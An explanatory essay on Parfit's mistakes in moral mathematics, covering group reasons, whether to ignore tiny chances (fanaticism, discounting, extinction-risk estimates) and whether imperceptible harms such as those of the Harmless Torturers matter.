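Parfit says in the draft that he owes much to Frank Jackson's "Group Morality" (1987), which observed that a group can have an alternative that none of its members has. In *Which Effects?* (1997), Jackson defended the assumption that only the effects of the particular act matter, which Parfit calls the second mistake. The essay appeared in *Reading Parfit*, a collection that was due about six years earlier with Parfit's responses, according to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine. The responses grew too long and were left out. So in 1997 Jackson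 was attacking a claim that Parfit had given up nine years earlier in an unpublished draft.

Petersson (2004) sets out Jackson's arguments and thinks they fail. One of them starts from Case Three, in which Y acts rightly because his killing of the poisoned Parfit saves someone else. Jackson thinks Y also does some good in Case Two, by sparing Parfit a painful death, and a consequentialist cannot care who gets the benefit. So Y should not be condemned in either case. Then there is no reason to condemn him in Case One either, where he does no more harm than in Case Two.

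Petersson answers that in Case Two Parfit is neither better nor worse off, because he loses a few minutes of life. But Parfit says that escaping the pain outweighs losing those minutes, so Jackson is right that Y does some good. Petersson's better answer, taken from Eggleston, is that Y's act depends on X's in Case Three but not in Case Two. However, that answer has the same odd result here as it did for the two Janes.

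Jackson also argues that if we condemn X in Case One, we must care about who does the killing. If X doesn't fire, Y does all the killing, and if X fires, they do it together. Nothing else is different, and consequentialists are supposed to care about how many people die, not who kills them. Eggleston replies that who does the killing can matter to how we assess someone's conduct even if it doesn't matter to how good the outcome is. He uses Jackson's own example, in which someone can either kill one of your parents or let you kill both. A consequentialist will say that this person does better to kill one. Petersson is not persuaded, and I agree with him, because killing one is better only in that fewer people die. Jackson's argument also assumes that consequentialists can't call an act wrong simply because it belongs to a set of acts with bad effects, and Eggleston is more convincing when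 he asks why they can't.

In Jackson's third argument, X's bullet kills Parfit just before Y's arrives, so Y has not even helped to cause the death. Jackson thinks that Parfit would have to acquit Y in that case but condemn him if the bullets land together, so the verdict on Y would depend on the details of what happened inside the victim's body. Petersson points out that Parfit's principles do not have this result. In both cases the victim would have lived only if both men had held their fire, so both belong to the group that harms him.

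Jackson's remarks about real killers support his case better than these three arguments. He stresses the killers' uncertainty, and says that if they planned the killing together, each contributed to the death by planning it. Parfit gives almost the same explanations in his draft. Together they cover most of what people had in mind when they rejected the second mistake, apart from rare cases, perhaps including that of the cod fishermen.

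### Do groups have reasons of their own?

Other philosophers still think we need to ask what the group should do. Alexander Dietz (2016), in *What We Together Ought to Do*, argues that a group can have reasons for action, as a person can. He takes Regan's case, which he traces to a 1965 paper by Allan Gibbard, and supposes that both people are stubborn and will choose the second-best option whatever the other does. It seems obvious that they should not both do this, and Dietz asks what explains this.

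Dietz concludes that the two of them had a decisive reason as a group to choose the better option, and ignored it. Other explanations of what went wrong fall short. We can't say that each should choose the better option, because the other is stubborn and this would lead to disaster. If we say that each should match the other, we leave out what is wrong when they match on the worse option. We can't blame them for failing to discuss it, because discussion would have changed nothing. We might say that they have bad characters, but Dietz thinks that what they *do* is wrong too. Nor is it enough to say that it would have been nice if they had chosen differently, as we might say about the weather, since the two of them could have done so.

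Parfit could accept most of this, since his extra sentence about what *we* should do means nearly the same thing. The practical question is whether a group's reason gives its members reasons they would not otherwise have. Christopher Woodard believes it can, even when the others will not co-operate. *Group-Based Reasons for Action* uses such reasons to explain our sense of what is obviously right in a game with the same numbers as Whiff and Poof's. Dietz describes how Woodard applies the idea to Bernard Williams's story of Jim, whom Pedro invites to shoot one captive so that the other nineteen can go free. On Woodard's account, Jim has a reason to refuse because the best thing he and Pedro could do together is to shoot no one, and he keeps this reason even though Pedro won't do his part.

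Dietz replies with an example. Suppose you and I ought to paint a house together, and my job is to mix the paint. If you abandon the project and I can't finish it alone, I have no reason at all to mix the paint. The view can also be dangerous. Jedenheim Edling (2019), in *Dietz on Group-Based Reasons*, illustrates Dietz's argument with a case in which two people save a million lives if both do B, a hundred if both do A, and nobody if one does A and the other does B. Suppose each member's reason is a thousandth as strong as the group's. The group has a reason worth a million lives to do B, so each member has one worth a thousand. If you are going to do A, I can save a hundred people by doing A too. But my reason to do B is stronger, so the view implies that I should do B and let them die. Making the fraction smaller doesn't help, because we can always raise the number of lives at stake.

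Dietz therefore proposes that I have a reason to do my part only when the group will carry out the act if I do. He also holds that this reason does not add to similar reasons I already have. If I complete a rescue that the others have begun, the lives I save already give me as strong a reason as I need. If the others won't do their part, the group's reasons give me no reason to do mine. He concludes, as Parfit does, that a group's reasons to do good never change what its members ought to do.

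They may still disagree about the two shooters who are certain of each other. On Dietz's principle, if you are going to shoot, I have a reason not to, because we should not together shoot an innocent man and we will if I fire. Parfit's later view cannot give this verdict. But Jedenheim Edling shows that the principle also gives me a reason against holding my fire. If I hold my fire while you shoot, we carry out a different combination of acts, and we have a reason against that too, because the man dies when we could have let him live. The two reasons cancel out, and it is absurd to think that I had any reason against holding my fire.

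He then tries a revision that compares only the combinations I can still bring about, given what you will do. This removes the absurd reason, but it also returns us to the counterfactual view, on which I have no reason against shooting because the man dies whether or not I shoot.

Jedenheim Edling considers only reasons to make outcomes better, but Dietz also thinks that groups have reasons not to harm people. Dietz could say that if I hold my fire and you shoot, you kill the man and we do not. There would then be a reason against my shooting with you and none against my standing aside. I think this is Dietz's best answer, but it requires me to care about whether I am one of the killers even though the same man dies either way, which Jackson said a consequentialist can't do. The group therefore helps explain why both shooters act wrongly only if we already think it matters who does the killing.

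### What the group is still good for

On Parfit's later view, people still have good practical reasons to think about groups. He mentions that act consequentialists might find it worthwhile to give one another hints about how to coordinate, such as which option to treat as the obvious choice in hard cases. They would still be applying act consequentialism.

We also need to think about the group to know what to suggest to it. Each of the four rescuers on the platform can see that leaving alone would lose fifty lives. They have to compare what all four could do to discover the extra hundred. Suppose one of them proposes that they split up, with a one in ten chance of convincing everybody. If the others carry on as before when he fails, the suggestion has an expected benefit of ten lives, and he can make it in a few seconds. A promise to leave if the others leave might raise the chance further,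 and an AI company that offers to slow down if its rivals do is making the same kind of promise. Each such proposal or promise is a single act, and we can judge it by the difference it makes.

Parfit also thinks that the idea of a group can act as what the philosopher C. D. Broad called a moral microscope. A driver who doesn't repair his exhaust in a city like Los Angeles does a tiny amount of harm to each of a great many people, and may find it hard to feel that this is serious. It can help him to remember that he and the other drivers are together making the whole city less healthy, and may be killing people with weak lungs. On Parfit's later view, the driver's act is wrong because of the total harm he himself causes, and thinking about the other drivers only helps him see that harm more clearly.

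## When is a chance small enough to ignore?

The driver with the broken exhaust almost certainly does a little harm to a great many people, whereas a voter in a large election has only a tiny chance of changing who governs the country. The third mistake on Parfit's list is to ignore such a small chance. People who make it often say that nobody can justify voting in a national election by its consequences alone.

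Parfit replied with a calculation about American presidential elections. Several writers agreed, he said, that a voter in a large state that either candidate might win has about one chance in a hundred million of deciding the result. He calls the candidates Superior and Inferior, and supposes that Superior's victory would on average benefit the two hundred million Americans, although a rich minority would lose. To find the expected benefit of a vote for Superior, we multiply the chance of deciding the election by the average benefit and by the number of Americans, and then subtract the costs of voting. If the average benefit is worth $10, the sum is

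(1 ÷ 100,000,000) × $10 × 200,000,000 − costs = $20 − costs.

So the vote is worth casting if it costs the voter and others less than $20. The voter's own expected gain is only a hundred-thousandth of a cent, so self-interest could not justify the trip, but altruism could.

Later estimates of the chance are higher. In *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012), Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin used forecasts from the week before the 2008 election. They multiplied the chance that a state's electoral votes would decide the presidency by the chance that the vote in that state would then be tied. The average American voter had about one chance in sixty million of deciding the election, and voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had about one in ten million. There were about three hundred million Americans by then, so if the average benefit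 to each was $10, a vote was worth about $50 on average and $300 in those four states. In a state where the chance was one in a billion, a vote would have been worth $3.

These calculations assume that the voter knows which candidate is better. Suppose she is only 60 per cent confident that Superior is better, and that being wrong would do as much harm as being right would do good. Subtracting the 40 per cent chance of harm from the 60 per cent chance of good leaves 20 per cent, so Parfit's $20 falls to $4. For many voters, doubts about the candidates may matter more than the small chance of deciding the election.

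Parfit's other example is about nuclear engineers. He accepts that worrying about one chance in a million of killing a single person may be irrational. But few of us think that an engineer may ignore the same chance of killing a million people, where the expected number of deaths is one. Engineers also run such chances again and again. Suppose that there are a hundred reactors, each with a thousand components, and that every component has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. In ten days, the engineers run the risk a million times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

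1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

After a month the chance is about 95 per cent. If the engineers had ignored every chance of one in a million or less, they would have ignored this entire risk.

Parfit argues that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when our act may affect a very large number of people, or when people will take the chance very many times. In either case, the large number roughly offsets the small chance. He writes that "when the stakes are very high, no chance, however small, should be ignored."

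The condition about repeated chances has stronger support than the condition about high stakes. When people take a chance very many times, a disaster becomes likely, and even someone who cares only about what will probably happen has a reason to prevent it. When the stakes are high but the chance comes only once, almost certainly nothing will happen whatever we do. Parfit's critics mostly accept what he says about repeated chances and object to his claim that "no chance, however small" should be ignored.

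### The case for ignoring tiny chances

Suppose you can use your boat to save ten people from drowning. A stranger asks you to lend it to him instead, and says he is a wizard who will use it to save a hundred billion billion people in another world. You do not believe him. But if you think there is even one chance in a billion billion that he is telling the truth, the expected number of people he will save is a hundred, and on Parfit's rule you should let the ten drown. Philosophers call this kind of result fanaticism. If we count every chance, whoever claims that the most lives are at stake can control what we do.

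The philosopher Bradley Monton thinks we should avoid this by treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), he argues for this using a similar case about a stranger's promises and the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. The player wins $2 if the first tails comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the player's expected winnings, because the prize doubles as the chance halves. The expected winnings therefore have no limit, and someone who cared only about them would pay everything he owned to play, although his chance of winning more than $8 is only one in eight. Monton concludes that people who always maximise expected value will sometimes end up poor for no good reason.

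According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Monton calls his proposal Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. The hard part is choosing the threshold. *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on the philosopher David Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, lists some candidates. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested ignoring probabilities of about one in a hundred thousand, and the mathematician Émile Borel one in a million. Monton's threshold is 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in two thousand trillion. Parfit's voter should ignore her chance of deciding the election if she uses Borel's threshold, but she should count it if she uses Monton's, because it is twenty million times larger than his threshold. Someone can therefore agree with Monton about the wizard and with Parfit about voting.

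Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for ignoring some small chances. Our evidence is usually too coarse to show exactly how probable a very improbable outcome is, and in such cases we sometimes have good reason to round the probability down to zero. This applies to the wizard, since we can't tell whether his chance is one in a billion billion or a million times less. But it doesn't apply to a lottery with a billion tickets, where each ticket's chance is tiny but exact. Parfit's examples are closer to the lottery, because polls and past results help us estimate the chance that a state will be tied, and engineers can test components.

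### What it costs to ignore them

Any threshold, however low, leads to strange choices near it. Suppose you can save a hundred people for certain, and someone offers you a 99 per cent chance of saving a thousand instead. Each further trade multiplies your chance by 0.99 and the number of people by ten. Each trade seems an improvement, but after two thousand of them you have less than one chance in five hundred million of saving anyone. The numbers of people are impossibly large, but the question is whether such a trade would be worth making if it were possible.

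In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that any view about such trades has one of three problems. It may be reckless, recommending that we give up a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of something vast. It may be timid, recommending at some point that we refuse a slightly lower chance of a gain, however much greater the gain would be. Or it may deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. Parfit's rule is reckless and Monton's is timid. With a threshold of one in a million, a discounter would accept the first 1,374 trades and refuse the next, although it lowers his chance by the same hundredth and offers the same tenfold gain.

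*Expected Value Fanaticism*, an introductory essay, also covers the idea of an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. With such a limit, some chances are so small that no prize could make up for them. But someone who holds this view is timid too, because close to the limit, saving another billion people would add almost no value.

A discounter also has to decide what counts as one possibility. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game in which you win a whole number of dollars, chosen at random between −1 and some very large number, say 9,999,998. You would win about $5 million on average and could lose no more than a dollar, so you should obviously play. But each of the ten million possible results has a probability of one in ten million. If the threshold is one in a million, you should ignore every result, and the game seems to be worth nothing. Pruss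 takes this as a reason to amend the proposal, not to abandon it. One natural repair is to group the results, since you are almost certain to win something. However, the discounter then needs a rule for grouping them, because the width of the groups determines whether their probabilities fall below the threshold.

Discounting can also lead someone to waste money by changing his mind predictably. Suppose that he ignores chances below one in a million, and that a gate has a one in a thousand chance of opening tomorrow. If it opens, he can either save one person for certain or take a one in ten thousand chance of saving a million. Today, his overall chance of saving the million is one in ten million, so he ignores it. His chance of saving the one person is one in a thousand, so he counts it. He therefore pays a dollar for a lock that will force him to save the one person if the gate opens. If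 it does open, his chance of saving the million rises to one in ten thousand, which is above his threshold, so he pays another dollar to remove the lock. He has then spent two dollars to have the choice he would have had for free. If the gate stays shut, he has still lost a dollar.

### A million people with one bolt each

Parfit was writing about large groups, and discounting small chances works badly when everyone in a large group does it. Suppose a saboteur has loosened one of a dam's million bolts, which all look the same, and the dam will burst unless somebody tightens it. A million people can each spend a minute tightening a different bolt, so each has a one-in-a-million chance of saving the town below. If they all ignore chances that small, nobody tightens a bolt and the town floods. If each instead multiplies the chance by the town's ten thousand residents, the expected benefit is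 a hundredth of a life for a minute's work, and they all tighten their bolts.

The discounter could reply that the million people should apply the threshold to their chance as a group, which is 100 per cent. But then he has to say which group. If the group includes everyone who will ever try to prevent a disaster, hardly any chance will fall below the threshold. He would also bring back the appeal to what people do together, which Parfit gave up in 1988. People who multiply and don't discount don't need that appeal here, because each gets the right answer by considering only his own bolt.

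A discounter with a low enough threshold can avoid this problem in practice. With Monton's threshold, the problem would arise only if about two thousand trillion people had one bolt each, which is about twenty thousand times as many people as have ever lived. With Borel's or Condorcet's threshold, a million people would be enough, and groups of that size are common.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend spending on the very long-term future partly by considering what society as a whole can do. In a passage that Reflective Altruism quotes, they point out that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet for a 35-mile bicycle ride or a seat belt for a 500-mile drive, though each trip carries only about a one in a million risk of death. They think it reasonable to suppose that a billion dollars of carefully targeted spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential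 catastrophe from AI, which is ten times higher. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that helmets and seat belts are sensible but treats them as ways of reducing an overall risk. It does not follow that we should make any sacrifice at all for a one-in-a-million chance of something very large. The figure for society also doesn't settle what one donor or worker should do, because their own chance of averting a catastrophe is much smaller.

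### Wanting to be sure of making a difference

People may also avoid long shots because they want to feel sure that they have done some good themselves. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) imagine a donor, Evie, who has $1,000 to give. She believes that preventing human extinction is so valuable that spending on it has the highest expected value. But there may be only one chance in a trillion trillion that her money would make the difference, whereas giving it to a health charity would probably do a modest amount of good. Many people in Evie's position choose the health charity and say they are averse to risk.

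Greaves and colleagues reply that this makes sense only if the risk Evie dislikes is the risk that *she* will achieve nothing. Someone who disliked risks to the world might well be more eager to prevent extinction. They use a coin toss to show how the two attitudes can conflict. The numbers below measure how good the world will be.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent does nothing | 10 | 0 |
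| If she does A | 20 | 10 |
| If she does B | 10 | 21 |
| Difference A makes | 10 | 10 |
| Difference B makes | 0 | 21 |

B is better for the world. Each act has a 50% chance of resulting in 10. Otherwise, the result is 21 with B and 20 with A. Someone who wants to be sure of making a difference may still choose A, because it adds 10 however the coin lands, while B may add nothing.

When several people have this preference, their choices can together lead to a result that is certain to be worse. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project or a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does a small harm, equivalent to losing, say, a tenth of a life. A risky project does no harm and has an even chance of saving four lives or none, and the two risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both men choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives, compared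 with the equivalent of 3.8 if both choose the safe one. But each prefers a certain 1.9 to an even chance of four or nothing, so both choose the safe project.

This is worse than the coordination problem that Whiff and Poof had. If Whiff and Poof both push, neither has any reason to stop, so a telephone call could solve their problem. Talking would not help Rio and Renzo, because each prefers the safe project whatever the other does. Greaves and colleagues prove that this cannot happen to people who maximise expected value and share the same values and beliefs about the world, because no member of such a group would want to depart alone from the combination of acts with the highest expected value. Rio and Renzo could also avoid the problem by caring about the difference they make together. But there is no obvious reason to stop at the two of them, and once they care about the difference that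 everyone makes, they are close to caring simply about how well things go.

A desire to be the one who helps may still have some value, perhaps because it makes a person's life more meaningful. Greaves and colleagues say only that this desire isn't pure benevolence, not that it is always wrong to act on it.

They also point out that although Evie's chance of making the difference is tiny, the chance that humanity will go extinct may not be. If she discounted only very unlikely *outcomes*, she would have no reason to ignore extinction. The same is true of Parfit's voter if, say, Superior has a 50 per cent chance of winning without her vote and a 50.000001 per cent chance with it. Neither chance is nearly small enough to ignore. In the dam case too, a flood is certain if nobody acts, so the townspeople should all count it. But the chance that the wizard will save his hundred billion billion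 people is tiny whatever you do, so you can ignore it and save the ten.

Discounting outcomes in this way therefore gives the answers most people want in all these cases. But it still has the difficulties with trades, with grouping the results of Pruss's game, and with the gate. Greaves and colleagues also cite the philosopher Petra Kosonen's finding that someone who ignores tiny chances of making a difference will have problems very like Rio and Renzo's.

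### Small reductions in the risk of extinction

The largest stakes in such calculations are those of human extinction. Longtermists, who think we should give great weight to the very long-term future, often say that even a minute reduction in this risk is worth more than almost anything else we could do. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, whose title borrows from Parfit, Thorstad (2024) argues that they overstate the value of reducing the risk. His objection is that they multiply small chances by far too many lives, not that they count small chances at all.

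His main example is a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a hundred years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, an earlier version of the paper, objects that humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to produce all those lives. For even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long, it would need to keep the risk of catastrophe below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent, roughly a hundred thousand times higher.

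We can see how much this matters by supposing that the risk stays the same. If humanity has a chance r of going extinct in each century, the expected number of centuries it will complete is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

When r is 20 per cent, this is four centuries, so surviving the present century is worth five centuries, including this one. At a billion lives per century, that is five billion lives rather than 10¹⁶. Reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ then saves an expected fifty lives rather than a hundred million.

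Thorstad also criticises a study of biological risks by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagine spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological extinction by a hundredth of its size. They assume that, without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth at any time for a million years. Thorstad says that this ignores background risk, meaning everything else that could wipe us out. He also thinks it more realistic to suppose that what we spend now will reduce the risk in our own century but not in every later one. One of their three ways of estimating the risk gives these costs for each year of life saved:

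| Total risk of extinction per century | If spending lowers biological risk in every century | If it lowers it only in this century |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $18 to $50 | – |
| 1 per cent | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 20 per cent | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities provide a year of life for about $100. Preventing biological extinction is more cost-effective than these charities on the original estimate, but at least seventy times less cost-effective if the total risk is 20 per cent.

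So people who want to persuade others to work on preventing extinction often use the wrong argument when they say that the risk is very high. If the risk is high in every century, there is less future to protect, and reducing any one danger does less good. A high risk now makes the work astronomically valuable only if the risk will soon fall a great deal and stay low, an assumption longtermists call the time of perils hypothesis.

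Thorstad's remaining objection is that longtermists estimate how many people the Earth or the galaxy could hold, not how many are likely to live. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries and are falling elsewhere. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, whereas MacAskill had imagined fifty million billion.

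Even with fast space travel, the pace of settlement matters. Christian Tarsney compares a sure gain in health with an equally expensive attempt to prevent extinction, and assumes that people will spread to the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. On his figures, the attempt is the better choice if the risk is below about 1.3 per cent per century. If each colony takes a thousand years to mature before sending settlers on, as Thorstad supposes, the risk has to be below about 0.15 per cent.

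When Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* Thorstad cites, commented that the allusion to Parfit was misleading. Parfit was attacking mistakes in common-sense moral arithmetic, he said, while Thorstad accepts the arithmetic and disputes assumptions about risk and population. The complaint is fair, because Parfit's (C6) tells us to compare the outcomes with and without our act, and Bostrom and Thorstad both do so but disagree about what the outcomes would be.

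Ord's more important reply is that Bostrom needs only some chance that the risk will fall that far, whether or not the people who reduce this century's risk bring this about. The nautilus family has lasted about five hundred million years, so very low risks are possible. Even a one in 400 chance that we would last as long would by itself make our expected future longer than the million years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. In his book, Ord made the same point as Thorstad about high risks, and he agrees that future generations would have to keep the risk down. He also thinks that allowing for a possible permanent decline in population would not change the expected value much.

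The figures for Bostrom's case support Ord. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent, and a 1 per cent chance that humanity becomes safe enough to produce all 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is then worth about a million lives, nearly all of them from the 1 per cent. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell 2025) concludes more generally that even if the most credible model implies low stakes, we should not feel assured of them when another credible model implies very high ones.

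In Reflective Altruism, Thorstad answers that Chappell has not justified the 1 per cent. Most of the countless possible claims about the distant future must have minute probabilities, because they exclude one another. Bostrom's calculation requires several bold claims about the future: that the risk is high now, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall to a tiny fraction of its present level, and that it will then stay there for a million years or more. Each time the longtermist answers a further doubt with "there's at least a 1 per cent chance", the expected value is divided by another hundred. After three such answers, the chance is one in a million, and Bostrom's hundred million lives become a hundred. That is still twice the fifty lives that come from assuming a constant risk. Bostrom also gives a much larger estimate of 10⁵² future people. On that estimate, a chance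 of one in 10⁴² would be enough to outweigh the fifty lives, but that chance is far below even Monton's threshold.

Thorstad also objects that anyone can name an unlikely disaster that would follow from preventing extinction. There may be some chance that, if humanity survives, a dictator called Carol will torture everyone for a very long time, in which case preventing extinction would do enormous harm. He says we need evidence about which claims are more likely, because we can't decide by seeing who names the larger number. Chappell had already allowed for high stakes that cancel each other out. In a comment under the post, he replied that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad cannot treat his own starting point as the default and require argument only from the other side.

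Chappell is right that neither side can assume its starting point without argument, but the probability is still very uncertain. A voter can use polls and past elections to find out whether her chance of deciding the election is one in ten million or one in a billion. Nobody has comparable evidence about whether humanity will be safe for ten million centuries, yet that determines whether the same small reduction in risk is worth fifty lives or a hundred million.

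## Can effects too small to notice make an act right or wrong?

Parfit thought that a tiny benefit, like a tiny chance of deciding an election, can matter a great deal when very many people are affected. The fourth mistake on his list is to ignore benefits and harms because they are tiny, and the fifth is to ignore them because nobody could notice them. He conceded that the case for counting tiny effects is weaker than the case for counting tiny chances, because it is plausible that a benefit nobody can notice is not a benefit, while a very small chance is clearly still a chance.

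Parfit was asking about acts whose effects on each person are too small to notice. He set aside cases in which the victim notices the harm but not its cause. If someone exposes you to radiation and you die of cancer twenty years later, he has clearly harmed you, even if you never learn why you fell ill.

Glover's 1975 paper contains the case on which all of Parfit's are based. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later the bandits are hungry again but have begun to doubt whether this is right. One of them settles the doubt by pointing out that each bowl holds a hundred baked beans and nobody can feel the difference that one bean makes. So this time each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers again lose their whole lunch, but each bandit believes that he has harmed nobody.

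Glover answers with a principle of divisibility. If it takes a hundred acts like the bandit's to make a noticeable difference to someone, the bandit has caused a hundredth of that difference. Since he did the same to a hundred people, he has done as much harm as if he had eaten one person's lunch. This reasoning resembles the share-of-the-total view, but it avoids that view's mistake as long as every missing bean does the same harm, because the average and marginal effects are then equal.

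Parfit's version, the Drops of Water, involves a water-cart that is not yet full. A thousand altruists each have a pint of water for a thousand wounded men with a painful thirst, and each pint they pour into the cart gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint. Parfit assumes that the water relieves the men's pain but does nothing for their health, because pain relief is the benefit that most plausibly has to be felt. A man who would otherwise drink nothing could notice a thousandth of a pint, so Parfit supposes that a hundred altruists have already poured in their pints, giving each man a tenth of a pint, and that after this nobody could notice a thousandth more.

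Each of the other nine hundred clearly ought to pour. But if unnoticeable effects cannot give anyone a reason to act, none of them has a reason, and the men will get a tenth of the water they could have had. It doesn't help to say that each altruist gives one man a whole pint, because the men share the water, and if one altruist kept his pint, no man would go without.

In 1984 Parfit explained the duty to pour with a claim about groups, (C10). It applies when the best outcome is the one that benefits people most, a group will benefit others if enough of its members act in a certain way, and the group will benefit them most if all its members act in that way. Each member who knows this, and believes that enough of the others will act, ought to act too. The nine hundred know that enough people have already poured to help the men, so each of them ought to pour.

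### The puzzle about thirst

Someone may object that the men are no worse off if one altruist keeps his pint, because they cannot tell the difference. Parfit replied with an argument that leads from this thought to an absurd conclusion:

1. Someone's pain cannot become better or worse unless he could notice the difference.
2. "At least as bad as" is transitive for pains: if one pain is at least as bad as a second, and the second is at least as bad as a third, then the first is at least as bad as the third.
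3. A man who will drink at least a tenth of a pint could not notice an extra thousandth.
4. So his thirst is at least as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, at least as bad with 102 as with 101, and so on up to 1,000.
5. So his thirst is at least as bad after a full pint as after a tenth of a pint.

Since a full pint obviously relieves thirst better, at least one premise is false. Parfit thought he could protect the premise about the extra thousandth by changing the numbers. If the men could notice a thousandth of a pint, we can imagine more men and more helpers, until each man's extra drop is too small to notice. That leaves the premises about noticing and transitivity as the ones that could be false.

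Parfit rejected the premise that people always notice changes in their pain. He held that pain is worse when the sufferer minds it more or more strongly wants it to stop, and that someone can mind his pain slightly less without being aware of it. People make small mistakes when they report other experiences, so there is no reason to think they never make them about pain. Parfit supported this with an imagined experiment in a talk near the end of his life at EAGxOxford, an effective altruism conference. A psychologist sometimes increases a painful stimulus and sometimes leaves it unchanged. A bell rings every five seconds, and the volunteers say whether their pain has seemed to get worse since the last bell. They might always answer no and yet be in much worse pain after a few minutes. He compared them to people watching a clock, who cannot see the hour hand move although it does.

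Someone who insists that pain cannot change unnoticeably can reject transitivity instead. They must then accept that a thousand pints can greatly relieve a man's thirst although no single pint relieves it at all. They also cannot say that unnoticeable effects never matter, because many acts together can make someone's pain much worse even if no single act does. Parfit concluded that we must give up the fifth mistake whichever premise we reject.

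### The Harmless Torturers

The same puzzle arises when people cause pain. In what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. Each victim starts the day in mild pain, and each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on his own victim's machine. The victim cannot notice the effect of any single turn, but by the end he is in severe pain. Even if no single turn is wrong, the torturer plainly acts wrongly, because his thousand turns together inflict severe pain.

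The torturers then rewire their machines so that each presses one button, which turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but now no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls these people the Harmless Torturers and says they are acting just as wrongly as they did in the Bad Old Days.

If pain can become worse unnoticeably, we can explain why each torturer acts wrongly by adding up the pain he inflicts. He inflicts a thousandth of a severe torture on each of a thousand people, which adds up to one whole torture. Otherwise we have to appeal to what the group does together, as Parfit's principle (C12) does for harms and (C10) does for benefits. (C12) applies when a group will make people suffer if enough of its members act in some way, and will make them suffer most if all of them do. If a member knows this and believes that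 enough of the others will act in that way, it is wrong for him to do so too.

Parfit saw a difficulty with the condition about suffering most. If pain cannot worsen unnoticeably, the victims suffer no more when all thousand torturers press than when 999 do, so (C12) does not imply that any of them acts wrongly. He said the claim needed a complicated qualification but did not give one. The same problem arises in the Drops of Water, where it also affects (C13), his claim that nobody has a reason to join a group that is too large. If unnoticeable benefits don't count, any of the nine hundred could keep his pint without reducing the benefit, so the group is always too large and none of them has a reason to pour. Parfit recommended the appeal to groups partly because people could accept it whether or not they believed in unnoticeable pain, but it avoids these problems only for those who do.

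### One torturer and his nephew

In 1984 Parfit believed in unnoticeable pain, but he still preferred the group explanation because of a case he calls the Single Torturer. One morning only one torturer comes to work. The victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as five hundred turnings would produce. He presses his button, which has the same effect on them as the five hundred and first turning on an ordinary day. He knows that nobody will notice the effect and nobody else will add to it.

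If the Harmless Torturers act wrongly because of the total suffering each of them adds, the Single Torturer must also act wrongly, since he adds the same amount. Parfit was inclined to accept this conclusion, but many people he knew were not. Those people could still condemn the Harmless Torturers as members of a group, so he based his case against them on what they do together.

By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind about appealing to groups. One of his reasons for the appeal had been that other kinds of case required it, and he no longer thought they did. He also replaced the Single Torturer with someone less sinister, so that our dislike of torturers would not affect our judgement. A torturer's innocent nephew is visiting, and his uncle offers him a turn on the machines, which are already half primed, as they would be if half the torturers had pressed their buttons. The uncle says that it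 is a holiday and that lightning caused a short circuit. The nephew is acting alone if this is true and with other people if it is a lie. Parfit asked how this could matter when the victims suffer the same either way. Those who appeal to the group have to say that the nephew cannot know whether it is wrong to press the button until he knows whether to believe his uncle's story.

The draft also includes notes for a missing section, where Parfit says that we cannot define the group without counting unnoticeable effects. Suppose that one torturer's button has come loose from its wire. He presses it like everyone else but adds nothing to anyone's pain. To explain why he is not one of those who cause the suffering, we have to say that the others' presses have real effects and his does not, which again relies on the effects of single acts.

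The draft's best argument compares pairs of cases, which Parfit calls Glover Pairs after Glover's bandits example. In one case of each pair, every person greatly affects one other person, while in the other, every person affects everyone very slightly.

| | Each person affects one other | Each person affects everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits | Takes one villager's hundred beans | Takes one bean from every bowl |
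| Water | Carries a pint to one wounded man | Pours a pint into the shared cart |
| Torturers | Turns one victim's switch a thousand times | Turns every victim's switch once |

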